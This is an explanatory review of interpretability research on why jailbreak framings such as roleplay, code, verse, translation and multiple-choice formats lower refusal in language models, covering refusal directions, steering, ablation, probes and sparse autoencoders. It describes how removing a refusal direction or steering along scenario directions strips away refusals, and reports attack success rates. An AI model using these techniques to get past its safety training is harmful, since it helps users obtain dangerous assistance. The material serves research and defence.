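# How scenario framing lowers refusal in language models: evidence from activation steering and sparse autoencoder concepts

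## Refusal, scenarios and directions in activation space

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud or a break-in. This training holds up fairly well when a user asks directly, but it often fails when the user puts the same request inside a story, a coding task or a form to fill in. The surrounding context is the *scenario*. A scenario is a *vulnerable scenario* for a model if the model answers harmful requests more often inside it than outside it. People usually call any prompt that gets past refusal training a jailbreak, so scenarios are one of several kinds of jailbreak.

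*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) found that roleplay scenarios greatly reduced refusal. Four open models received harmful requests from two public test sets, each first stated plainly and then placed inside four roleplay scenarios. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests, depending on the model and test set, and between 0% and 10.4% of the roleplay requests, averaged over the four scenarios. The comparison is flawed because three of the models received a short system message (a standing instruction ahead of the user's text) with the plain requests but not with the roleplay requests. But refusal also fell sharply in the fourth model, Gemma, whose format has no place for a system message.

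Refusal rates are one way to measure this. The other is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests to which a judge finds that the model gave a harmful answer:

ASR = (answers the judge labels harmful) / (all answers)

The judge is usually another language model. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) used three judge models, counted an answer as harmful when at least two of them agreed, and had people check a sample of 600 answers. By that measure, 20 harmful requests written in verse had an average ASR of 62% across 25 commercial and open models from late 2025. A poem rewords the request instead of surrounding it, so it isn't strictly a scenario, but the failure is of the same kind because the model refuses a request in one form and answers it in another.

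One explanation for why scenario framing lowers refusal makes three claims, each of which could be false while the others are true. The first is that scenarios activate particular *directions* inside the model, which are roughly patterns of internal activity that represent properties of the text. The second is that these directions make the model less likely to refuse. The third is that a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that breaks internal activity into thousands of separate components, can find the scenarios in which a model is vulnerable without anyone having to guess them first.

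Earlier researchers had found directions that control refusal, and others had found internal features that respond to jailbreak prompts, but the two findings had not been linked. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Deng and colleagues (July 2026) proposed that a scenario activates internal concepts, that these concepts change the model's tendency to refuse, and that this tendency shapes the reply. Someone who tests scenarios by trying them out sees only the scenario and the reply. The paper reports evidence for each step from steering experiments, a search through an SAE's dictionary and attacks on real models.

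### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in that model. A layer doesn't replace the vector it receives. It computes a change and adds it, in two steps. For the token at position i:

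x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Attention brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token's vector at a time. A token's *residual stream* is the running sum for that token through the layers, and its *activations* are the values in that sum at a given layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, which is the first token of the reply.

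Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so a vector inserted at layer 12 is still in the sum at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the activations at the first word of a request contain no information about the words after it. Only the positions at the end of the prompt can reflect the whole prompt, including the scenario.

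Chat models also wrap every request in a fixed template, a few special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Researchers often measure activations at these tokens because they are identical in every prompt and come last before the answer. Each activation is identified by its layer and token position, and a direction that works at one layer and position may do little at another.

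### Finding a direction, adding it, removing it

Many properties of text seem to correspond to directions in this space, so that moving the activations in a property's direction makes the model behave as though the text had more of that property. This hypothesis has often been supported, but nobody has shown that it holds for every property.

The simplest way to find a direction is the *difference in means*. Collect activations at one address for two groups of prompts, average each group, and subtract. For refusal:

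r = mean activation on refused prompts − mean activation on answered prompts

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of 4,096. Two refused prompts give (4, 5) and (6, 7), with mean (5, 6). Two answered prompts give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 2). Subtracting the answered mean from the refused mean gives r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives a unit vector in the same direction, v = (0.6, 0.8), which is the *refusal direction* in this toy model.

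*Steering* adds the direction to the activations while the model runs:

h → h + αv

Steering changes an activation h to h + αv, where α sets the strength. If h = (2, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5, the result is (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5). The activation's component along v, which is the dot product h·v, rises from 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 to 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. A negative α lowers this component.

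*Ablation* removes the component along v and leaves everything else alone:

h → h − (h·v)v

For h = (5, 5), the component along v is 7, so ablation gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with v is zero. Ablating the original (2, 1) gives the same result. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation subtracts each activation's own component along v.

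The same recipe yields a *scenario direction*. Take n requests, record the activations for each one with and without the scenario, and average the differences:

s = (1/n) × Σ [h(request inside the scenario) − h(request alone)]

Pairing cancels out the topic of each request, but the difference in means still includes everything else that differs on average between the two groups. A prompt inside a story is fictional, but it is also longer and probably contains an instruction about how to write the answer. The vector s mixes all of these differences, so calling it "the fiction direction" is an interpretation.

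### The refusal direction

The refusal direction comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the harmless mean from the harmful mean at every layer and every template position after the instruction. This gives 160 candidate directions in Llama 3 8B (five positions, 32 layers). They kept only candidates that caused refusals when added, barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts when ablated, and didn't come from the last fifth of the layers. From these, they chose the one whose ablation lowered refusal most on a separate validation set. The direction chosen for Llama 3 8B came from layer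 12.

To test the direction, they ablated it at every layer and token position and gave the models 100 harmful instructions. They scored each answer twice, once by looking for stock refusal phrases and once with a classifier that detects harmful content. The two scores can disagree because an answer can be harmless without refusing. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, Llama 3 70B with the direction removed explained that the Earth is round. In Llama 3 8B, ablation reduced the share of answers with a refusal phrase from 0.95 to 0.01 and the share classified as safe from 0.97 to 0.15. All 13 models showed the same pattern to some degree.

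Arditi and colleagues also did the opposite, adding the direction at a single layer while the models processed 100 harmless instructions. The models began refusing these instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

Ablation did little damage to other abilities. Scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics mostly stayed within the margin of error, though accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell in every model. Subtracting the direction in Llama 3 8B cut refusal phrases to 0.01, just as ablation did, but it raised the model's prediction error on its own ordinary answers from 0.195 to 0.441, compared with 0.213 for ablation. One would expect this from the toy example, because subtraction moves harmless prompts by the full amount even though they had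 little of the direction to begin with, which gives them activations that rarely occur in the model.

The researchers chose each direction for its ability to switch refusal off and on, so we would expect it to do both on similar prompts. The more surprising results are that all 13 models had such a direction and that it still worked on test prompts not used to choose it.

Arditi and colleagues point out that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. They found some support for this in the base versions of four chat models, where the direction was already strong on harmful prompts and weak on harmless ones before any training to follow instructions or refuse. Refusal training seems to have reused an existing representation. The direction is also not the only one that controls refusal, since *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner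 and colleagues, 2025) and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) each report several.

The 2024 paper also contains early, indirect evidence about scenarios. The researchers took a string of gibberish that gets Qwen 1.8B to comply when added to the end of a harmful request, and measured how strongly the refusal direction showed in the activations at the last token. It was strong for the request alone and for the request followed by a random string of the same length, but the effective string reduced it to about the level of a harmless request. So text next to a request can suppress the refusal direction even when the request itself is unchanged. This was one string in one small model, and gibberish is very different from a story, so the result only makes the second claim plausible.

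### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A difference in means gives a direction. To put a number on how strongly a model tends to refuse a particular prompt, researchers often fit a *linear probe*, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant:

score = w·h + b

Logistic regression fits the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples so that refused prompts score high and answered prompts score low. A penalty keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample. In the toy example, w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −5.3 give the average refused prompt a score of 2.5 and the average answered prompt a score of −2.5. The logistic function turns 2.5 into an estimated 92% chance of refusal.

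Peng and colleagues compute their *refusal score* with a probe fitted to final-layer activations at one of the template tokens, using 2,800 examples, half of them refusals. A higher score means a stronger internal tendency to refuse. The score has no fixed scale. It is measured before the model writes anything, so a study can find a fall in the refusal score without a rise in ASR, or the reverse.

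Both methods need labels, which means that someone must decide in advance what to look for. That is fine for refusal. It's no use for discovering scenarios nobody has thought of, and this is where SAEs come in. An SAE learns from unlabelled activations to rewrite each one as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the version that Peng and colleagues use, the TopK SAE. It works in two steps:

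z = TopK(W_enc(h − b_enc))

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc computes one number for every entry in the dictionary. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder matrix W_dec rebuilds the activation from those k numbers. The two b's are constant offsets, and some versions use the same one in both places. Training adjusts the matrices to minimise the average *reconstruction loss* ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original activation and the copy. Older designs limited how many numbers were nonzero by penalising their size, which also shrank the ones needed to rebuild the activation. TopK avoids this penalty by setting the count directly.

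The toy model's activation h = (5, 5) can be encoded with a dictionary of four directions: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Without offsets, the encoder takes the dot product of h with each direction and returns 5, 5, 7 and −1. With k = 1, only the 7 is kept, and the decoder returns 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6). The error is (0.8, −0.6), so the loss is 1. The SAEs of Peng and colleagues have 65,536 entries and keep 64, about one in a thousand.

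Each entry in z corresponds to a *feature*, which has an activation value (its number in z) and a decoder direction (its column in W_dec). Features come without labels, so a *concept* is a feature together with the meaning someone has assigned to it, usually after reading the texts on which it is most active.

Why can a decoder column serve as a steering direction? Each column has as many entries as the activation does, so it is already a vector in the model's own space. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) puts the arithmetic plainly: the paper treats the decoder as a list of such vectors, from which the SAE selects a few and takes their weighted sum. Write dᵢ for column i. The reconstruction is then

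ĥ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Raising zᵢ by a changes ĥ by exactly a × dᵢ. Adding a × dᵢ to the real activation h makes the same change inside the model and leaves the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged. This is the steering formula with a dictionary entry in place of a difference in means. An SAE with 65,536 features therefore provides 65,536 candidate directions without requiring any labeled prompts.

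The argument has two limits. First, dictionary entries overlap, so adding one can raise others. In the toy dictionary, adding (0.6, 0.8) also increases the dot products with (1, 0) and (0, 1). Second, the SAE is trained only to copy its input accurately, so the language model may not use direction dᵢ at all, or may use it for something other than what its most active texts suggest. Only an experiment on the model can show whether and how it uses dᵢ.

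### Accompaniment, sufficiency and necessity

"This direction explains why the scenario works" can mean at least three things, and they call for different experiments.

To test whether the direction accompanies the effect, it's enough to record activations and check whether the direction is stronger, or the refusal score lower, in the cases where the model answers. Probes and SAEs provide this kind of evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded there, but this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer could cause both the activations and the refusal. The paper also cites cases in which a probe was highly accurate but steering along the same direction didn't reliably change behaviour.

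A direction is *sufficient* for an effect if adding it is enough to produce that effect. For scenarios, the test is to add the scenario direction to a plain harmful request, without any of the scenario's text, and see whether refusal falls. If it does, the direction has a causal influence under the conditions tested. By the standard of Joshi and colleagues, that still doesn't show that the direction is *the* mechanism or that real scenarios work through it. The test also needs to rule out the simpler explanation that adding almost any direction strongly enough disturbs refusal.

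To test whether the scenario direction is *necessary* for the drop in refusal, researchers can ablate it while leaving the scenario's text in place and see whether the model goes back to refusing. In a study of word meaning, *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) injects SAE features into neutral inputs to test sufficiency and removes them from inputs that have the relevant property to test necessity.

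Arditi and colleagues ran both tests and concluded that their direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. This doesn't establish that a scenario direction is necessary or sufficient for a scenario's effect, though the two claims are easy to confuse.

Showing that an internal change is sufficient to make a model answer doesn't show that it's necessary, or the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this with logic gates in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose that either of two changes, A or B, is enough to make the model answer. Adding A alone then works, so A is sufficient. But removing A from a prompt that triggers both doesn't restore refusal, because B is still there, so A isn't necessary. If the model instead answers only when both changes are present, A is necessary because removing it restores refusal, but adding A alone doesn't make the model answer.

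A story could easily lower refusal both because it is fiction and because it asks for text in a fixed format, with either one enough by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe network components that do little until an experimenter disables another one, and then make up for part of the loss. In one study they made up for about 70% of it. So if a model still answers after someone ablates the fiction direction, that direction may still have caused much of the drop in refusal before the ablation.

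## Measuring refusal and perceived harm with and without a scenario

Every test of sufficiency or necessity needs a measure of refusal inside the model. Peng and colleagues use their refusal probe for this, and they report changes in its score for both the steering experiments and the dictionary search. Those results are therefore about refusal only if the probe measures refusal.

### The refusal probe

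The probe's 2,800 examples come from BeaverTails, a public collection of safety-related questions and answers, and a judge labelled each reply as a refusal or not.

The researchers also had to decide at which token to read the activations. The candidates were the template tokens after the user's text. At each one they fitted a probe to the instruction-tuned (chat) model and another to its base version. Both probes used the same examples. Each learned from four fifths of them and was scored on the rest, and the researchers chose the token with the largest gain:

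gain = accuracy of the instruction-tuned model's probe − accuracy of the base model's probe

In all three models studied, the gain was concentrated at a single template token. The penalty on the weights was set separately for each model and was 100 times stronger for Ministral than for Qwen, so raw refusal scores aren't comparable between models.

The rule assumes that the best place to read refusal is where later training changed the activations most. If the base probe and the later probe score 94% and 96% at one token, and 70% and 85% at another, the rule picks the second token because the gain is larger, even though the first predicts refusal better. This choice is reasonable if the base probe detects only the topic of the request, because the gain then isolates what refusal training added, but it is less reasonable if the base model already refuses.

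The base models did refuse, to very different degrees. Peng and colleagues put 200 harmful requests from a test set called GuidedBench directly to each model, with no scenario:

| Model | Base model refused | Instruction-tuned model refused | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.5% | 100% | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5% | 96% | 48.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 29.5% | 85.5% | 56 |

The comparison with the base model is useful for Llama and Ministral but much less so for Qwen, because later training changed the outcome of only five of Qwen's 200 requests. Qwen's gain in probe accuracy was also small, and Peng and colleagues infer that its base model already contains a lot of information about refusal.

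So the rule is least well supported for Qwen. Base models have also had little training on chat templates, and chat training could make a template token more informative about many properties, including refusal. Fitting probes for an unrelated property at the same tokens would show whether the gain is specific to refusal.

Results from another model family, the open OLMo models, fit the earlier finding of Arditi and colleagues that such representations predate refusal training. The exploratory report *harmfulness directions in olmo* found that directions from late pretraining checkpoints already steer the finished chat model modestly, while directions from checkpoints after pretraining steer it much more.

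A bigger problem is that the probe may measure harm instead of refusal. Arditi and colleagues raised the same doubt about their own direction. Refused prompts are usually more harmful than answered ones, and using equal numbers of refusals and answers doesn't balance the examples for harm. A lower refusal score might then mean that the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or that it does represent the harm and is going to answer anyway.

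### Hidden harm or blocked refusal

The two main rival accounts of how scenarios lower refusal differ on perceived harm, meaning how strongly the model's activations represent the request as harmful. On the *hidden-harm* account, the scenario disguises the request, so the model doesn't represent it as harmful and has no reason to refuse. On the *blocked-refusal* account, the model still represents the request as harmful, but the scenario keeps this from leading to a refusal. Because both accounts predict a lower refusal score, telling them apart requires measuring perceived harm separately.

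Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, including the template. They had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the instruction are missing, which suggested that refusal often forms at those tokens.

Harm and refusal usually go together, so the informative prompts are the exceptions, harmful instructions that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At each position, the researchers averaged the activations of refused harmful prompts (μ₁) and of answered harmless prompts (μ₂). They then checked which average an exception h was closer to. One version of the score is

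s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂)

where cos is the cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

In some cases the model's behaviour didn't match the harmfulness of the instruction. At the last token of the instruction, the activations for these exceptions grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful instruction that the model answered was still closer to the other harmful ones. At the end of the prompt they grouped by behaviour, and the same instruction was closer to the harmless ones that the model had answered. Subtracting one group's average activation from the other's gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues.

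This doesn't quite show that activations at the end of the prompt encode refusal. The longer write-up of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* notes that they might also track harm, with the model misjudging the exceptions. To test this, the researchers asked models whether an instruction could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as a reply. For harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

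The second result is weak evidence on its own, since a refusal direction should promote words like "No" anyway. The harmful instructions provide stronger evidence, because there the refusal direction pushed the reply from "Certainly" towards "No", so the model denied that a plainly dangerous request could cause harm. The direction seems to promote words of refusal regardless of their meaning in context. In the comments on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers accept that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name.

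Zhao and colleagues then took both measurements on jailbreak prompts. The refusal reading was low overall, but the harmfulness reading stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak, as the blocked-refusal account predicts. A detector they built from the harmfulness reading alone caught 75% of the persuasion prompts that had got past Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. Qwen2's activations therefore represented most of these requests as harmful even though it answered them. The 25% of prompts that the detector missed look more like cases of hidden harm.

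Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, also came down on the side of blocked refusal. They worked with benign, harmful and jailbreak prompts. What separates harmful or jailbreak prompts from benign ones is the *toxic concept*, and what separates jailbreak prompts from plain harmful ones is the *jailbreak concept*. To extract a concept, they paired prompts from two of the sets at random, subtracted the last-token activations within each pair, and stacked the differences as the rows of a matrix D. They then found the direction along which the differences are largest:

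v = the unit vector that maximises ‖Dv‖²

When the differences have a large average, v points in nearly the same direction as that average, so this method gives a similar result to the difference in means. The toxic concept was present in both harmful and jailbreak prompts, but only jailbreak prompts activated the jailbreak concept, which often aligned with words such as "sure" and "yes".

A detector that checks for both the toxic and jailbreak concepts had an average F1 score of 0.94 across five open models and nine attacks. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) But good detection doesn't show that the jailbreak concept lowers refusal. When the concept is derived from random pairs of prompts, it also includes any consistent difference in length or layout, which a detector can use just as well. Zhang and colleagues also strengthened the toxic concept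 and weakened the jailbreak concept in flagged prompts, and the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 2%. Because they changed both concepts at once, we can't tell which change mattered.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that the effect of a jailbreak on refusal and perceived harm depends on its type. They computed harmfulness and refusal directions for Llama-3.1-8B from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then took readings at layer 27 for successful jailbreaks. They also took readings during the reply, using a separate pair of directions for its first 32 tokens.

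| Prompt | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Both during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | high | high | high |
| Persona framing | high | low | high |
| Rewritten request | low | high | high |
| Code | low | low | moderate |

Persona framing fits the blocked-refusal account, and code seems to fit the hidden-harm account. The rewritten requests fit neither account well, because the model answered them even though the refusal direction was active. A high reading along this direction therefore doesn't guarantee a refusal. Chua and colleagues computed the refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts without checking which ones the model refused, so only the token position distinguishes "refusal" from "harmfulness" here.

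They interpret the readings during the reply as the model recognising harm too late to change course. That may be right, but by then the activations also reflect the harmful text the model has just written, so we would expect them to show some sign of harm anyway.

Chua and colleagues also found that the refusal and harmfulness directions are most similar around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers. Measuring refusal in the middle layers of this model therefore partly measures harmfulness as well.

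Other studies are split in the same way. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found lower harmfulness readings for successful jailbreaks in most of its models, which supports the explanation that jailbreaks hide the harm from the model. But *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* found that probes could detect harmful prompting with up to 99% accuracy before the models responded, and that the signal persisted when they complied.

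Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, found something like both patterns when they varied the language of the request. Translation, like verse, isn't strictly a scenario, but their design is unusually careful because each of 385 harmful requests has a harmless twin of the same structure and length, and both go through the same translation. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in high-resource languages such as Spanish and German, and over 70% in languages with much less training data.

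The measure of perceived harm was the AUC of a probe, which is the chance that the probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). For all but the lowest-resource languages, the AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers on, even in languages where the models often answered harmful prompts. For Yoruba and Zulu, it fell close to 0.5 in the late layers. It looks as if something blocks refusal in mid-resource languages even though the models represent the harm, while in the lowest-resource languages the late layers no longer represent it clearly.

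The middle of the range is hard to interpret because Ifebi and colleagues fitted a new probe for each language. A new probe can detect harm in whatever form a language encodes it, but the rest of the model might not respond to that form. The harmfulness directions for other languages differed from the English ones by 40 to 65 degrees even for high-resource languages. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the refusal mechanism is intact but receives too weak a signal. This is a third possibility between the two accounts, in which the model encodes harm in a form that a researcher can decode but that doesn't trigger refusal.

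### A change of format

Multiple-choice questions are a useful test case because this document format changes very little about the subject of a request. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used WMDP, a set of 3,668 questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each question with its original four options and in an open-ended form without them.

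Llama refused in about 10% of its open-ended replies and Qwen in about 1.3%. The models almost never refused multiple-choice versions, even of questions that Llama refused most of the time in open-ended form. They answered often-refused questions correctly about as often as other questions, so they had the knowledge to answer them.

The researchers computed a refusal direction from BeaverTails and measured its cosine with the activations. In Llama, at layer 11, the results were:

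| Prompt | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Often-refused question, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions, multiple-choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless comparison prompts | about 0.03 |
| Harmful comparison prompts | about 0.34 |

The format removed almost all of the signal that distinguished these questions from harmless prompts. The difference in Qwen was in the same direction but much weaker, and Epifantsev and colleagues treat it as only suggestive. Qwen had refused so few questions that they could compare only groups of 40 and 27.

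The instruction to reply with a single letter mattered more than the options themselves. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused, adding this instruction cut the probability of a refusal's usual first word from about 0.5 to 0.05. Merely describing the task as multiple choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52.

Epifantsev and colleagues think that choosing a letter competes with refusing. In Llama, disabling the ten attention heads (separate units within the attention step) that contributed most to the answer letters raised the probability of the refusal word from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads changed little. But with those ten heads disabled, the correct letter still had a probability of about 0.64, and in Qwen refusal didn't come back, so competition in these heads accounts for only part of the effect.

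It also can't account for the cosines. Llama chooses a letter at layers 15 to 18 and the disabled heads are in layers 24 to 31, but the refusal signal is already weak at layer 11, and later layers can't affect earlier ones. Something in the format must therefore lower the signal before the model chooses a letter. The format might block refusal, or it might make the question register as less harmful. The study can't easily distinguish these explanations because it didn't measure harmfulness separately, and layer 11 is close to where Chua and colleagues found the refusal and harmfulness directions most alike in the same model.

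### Why readings can't settle the cause

Adding a scenario changes a prompt's length, format, topic and sometimes language at once, so a measurement can change even when the perceived harm of the request does not.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examined readings along a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction, the position that Zhao and colleagues recommend. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the identity of that token explained the readings. A request that ends in a question mark may therefore get a different harmfulness reading from the same request inside a code block that ends in a bracket, because of the punctuation.

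An activation's cosine with the refusal direction can fall even when its refusal component stays the same, because the cosine also depends on the rest of the activation. For example, an activation with a component of 2 along the refusal direction and 5 at right angles to it has a cosine of 2/√(4 + 25), or about 0.37. If a new format raises the other component to 10, the cosine falls to 2/√(4 + 100), or about 0.20, although the refusal component is still 2. This could explain some of the drop in the multiple-choice study.

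Harmless twins, like those of Ifebi and colleagues, deal with part of the problem. A researcher can put both twins into the scenario and compare the gaps:

change in perceived harm = (harmful − harmless, inside the scenario) − (harmful − harmless, outside it)

Suppose a harmful request has a harmfulness reading of 8 outside a story and 5 inside it, while a harmless request has readings of 2 and −1. The story lowered both readings by 3 and left the gap between them at 6, so the lower reading for the harmful request does not mean that the story hid the harm.

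Even accurate measurements of harmfulness and refusal don't show whether one affected the other. Both were low in the code prompts of Chua and colleagues. The code may have hidden the harm, so the model had nothing to refuse, or it may have lowered the two separately, so refusal would have been low even if the model had recognized the harm. Both explanations fit the same measurements. Researchers could test them by keeping the code prompt fixed, adding the harmfulness direction back to the model's activations, and checking whether it starts to refuse.

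## Steering along scenario directions

Adding a scenario direction to a plain request tests whether that direction can lower refusal without any of the scenario's text.

### Twelve scenario directions in Llama

Peng and colleagues ran this experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took 200 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and put each into the same scenario. They recorded the layer 27 activations of the plain and scenario versions at the last token of the user's text. The scenario direction d is the average of the 200 differences between the two versions' activations.

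They used an average rather than a fitted probe because, with only 200 pairs, a probe might pick up chance patterns. They then scaled d to a length of 100 and added it to the activations at every token of the user's text in the plain request, again at layer 27.

The researchers measured the refusal score at the final layer with the probe they had fitted to BeaverTails. They tested every scenario on the same 50 requests, chosen because each scored at least 8 without steering (mean 9.44).

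| Scenario | Mean score after steering | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction (a play) | −2.44 | −11.88 |
| Professional role | −2.17 | −11.60 |
| Document format (table) | 3.22 | −6.22 |
| Fiction (other) | 3.73 | −5.71 |
| Code (Python) | 4.20 | −5.24 |
| Code (JavaScript) | 6.22 | −3.22 |
| Change of tense (future) | 7.22 | −2.22 |
| Change of tense (past) | 7.35 | −2.09 |
| Document format (academic prose) | 7.90 | −1.54 |
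| Document format (encyclopedia article) | 8.11 | −1.33 |
| Document format (meeting minutes) | 9.40 | −0.04 |
| Change of language | 9.40 | −0.04 |

One strength of the design is that the probe reads a template token after the user's text, and the researchers did not steer that token. If they had steered the token they scored, the score could have changed merely because the added vector had a component along the probe's weights. Here, the vector can affect the score only if attention in the last few layers carries its influence to the template token. The researchers also calculated d without refusal labels, so nothing in the procedure forces the score to fall.

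Peng and colleagues conclude that steering along scenario directions "consistently" reduces refusal scores, and the mean fell in all twelve rows of their table. The size of the fall varied widely, however. The largest is about 300 times the smallest, and two directions had almost no effect. Only two others brought the mean below zero, where the probe switches from predicting a refusal to predicting an answer. Under the logistic function, the starting score of 9.44 corresponds to a 99.99% chance of refusal, −2.44 to 8%, and the next score in the table, 3.22, to 96%. These percentages are rough because the probe was not fitted to steered activations, but ten of the twelve directions leave the mean score well above zero.

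The table may not include every scenario the researchers tried. Its caption describes the twelve listed as the scenarios with negative changes, and the paper doesn't say how many were tested. The main text refers to twelve predefined scenarios, which sounds like the full set, but the caption leaves open that others raised the score and were left out. The number tried matters a lot to whether the score fell "consistently". If each direction were equally likely to raise or lower the score, twelve falls in twelve attempts would happen by chance about once in 4,096 times, while twelve falls in 24 attempts would be exactly what we'd expect.

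Luck of this kind is a less plausible explanation for a fall of nearly 12 points than for a fall of 1 or 2. But Peng and colleagues report no random-direction control, so we don't know how large a fall an arbitrary vector of length 100 can cause. The closest substitute is the two directions that failed. They had the same length as the others but left the score unchanged, which is some evidence, though from only two directions, that a strong disturbance isn't enough by itself to lower the score.

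The paper also gives no measure of spread across the 50 requests, so the mean change of −1.33 could come from small drops on every request, or from large drops on a few and increases on the rest. It describes no separate test set, so the 50 requests appear to be a subset of the 200 used to compute the directions. This overlap is probably a minor flaw, because each request contributes only 1/200 of an average that nobody tuned to lower refusal, but it means the experiment can't show whether the directions work on new requests.

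The experiment's most important omission is that the model never generated any text. The appendix acknowledges that the experiment tests control over the representation, not the jailbreak rate. It still concludes that steering suppresses refusal behavior, although the data show only that the refusal score fell.

### Selection, strength and depth

It makes sense to choose requests with a refusal score of at least 8, since steering along a direction can't suppress a refusal that wasn't going to happen. But these scores are near the top of the range, so a disturbance has more room to lower them than to raise them, which makes a drop more likely.

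Suppose four requests have refusal scores of 10, 9, 3 and −2, with a mean of 5, and a useless vector removes whatever distinguished them, so that all four score 5. The overall mean stays the same. But someone who steered only the two requests above 8 would see their mean fall from 9.5 to 5, and might well conclude that the vector suppresses refusal. Steering the low-scoring requests too would reveal the mistake, because their scores would rise.

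The strength of 100 is hard to interpret because every direction was given the same length. This makes the scenarios comparable but discards how far each one moves the activations. If the average difference is 5 units long for one scenario and 50 for another, a push of 100 is 20 times the natural shift for the first and twice that for the second. Peng and colleagues don't report these lengths. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, warn that overly strong steering takes activations outside the range in which the model works normally and can produce nonsense.

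Testing only one strength can also hide a direction's effect. In a separate test, Peng and colleagues tried 18 strengths for directions from their SAE, and some refusal scores fell and then rose again as the strength increased. This happened more often in Llama and Ministral than in Qwen. So a change of −0.04 at a strength of 100 might mean that the direction has no effect, or that a lower strength would have reduced the score.

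Layer 27 is also late in a model with 32 layers. In the same model, Chowdhury and colleagues found that components in layers 10 to 15 had a large influence on whether roleplay succeeded. Kumar and Ahuja looked for small sets of changes that restore refusal on jailbreaks that had worked. The changes that mattered most were at the tokens of the request in early layers, and almost all at punctuation and template tokens in later layers. Peng and colleagues steered every token of the user's text at a depth where, on this evidence, most of those tokens no longer matter much. Their result shows that the last layers respond to a large change at layer 27, but a real scenario may have most of its effect in earlier layers.

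When a fixed scenario's text comes at the end of the prompt, all 200 scenario prompts end with the same token, and d includes whatever that token contributes. Part of a "table" direction, for example, could just reflect a closing bracket. Harmfulness readings at this position have the same problem.

### Vectors from 25 types of jailbreak

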